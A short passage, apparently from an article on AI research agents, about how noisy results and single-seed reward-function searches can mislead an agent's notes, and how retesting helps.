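Notes can make this worse if the agent records a lucky result as a general lesson, but they can also help if the agent repeats its experiments. While improving instructions for a question-answering model, ReASearch retested its best version, which scored 4.2 points lower the second time. It then decided to trust a change only if it consistently improved the score by 3 to 5 points.

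The reward-function experiments are the closest of these comparisons to ordinary research because every attempt is a full training run. But Li, Tan and Wang used the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) for every attempt during the search, and retrained only the selected formulas with five other seeds. The agent's log therefore couldn't show whether a formula was good in general or happened to work well with that seed.
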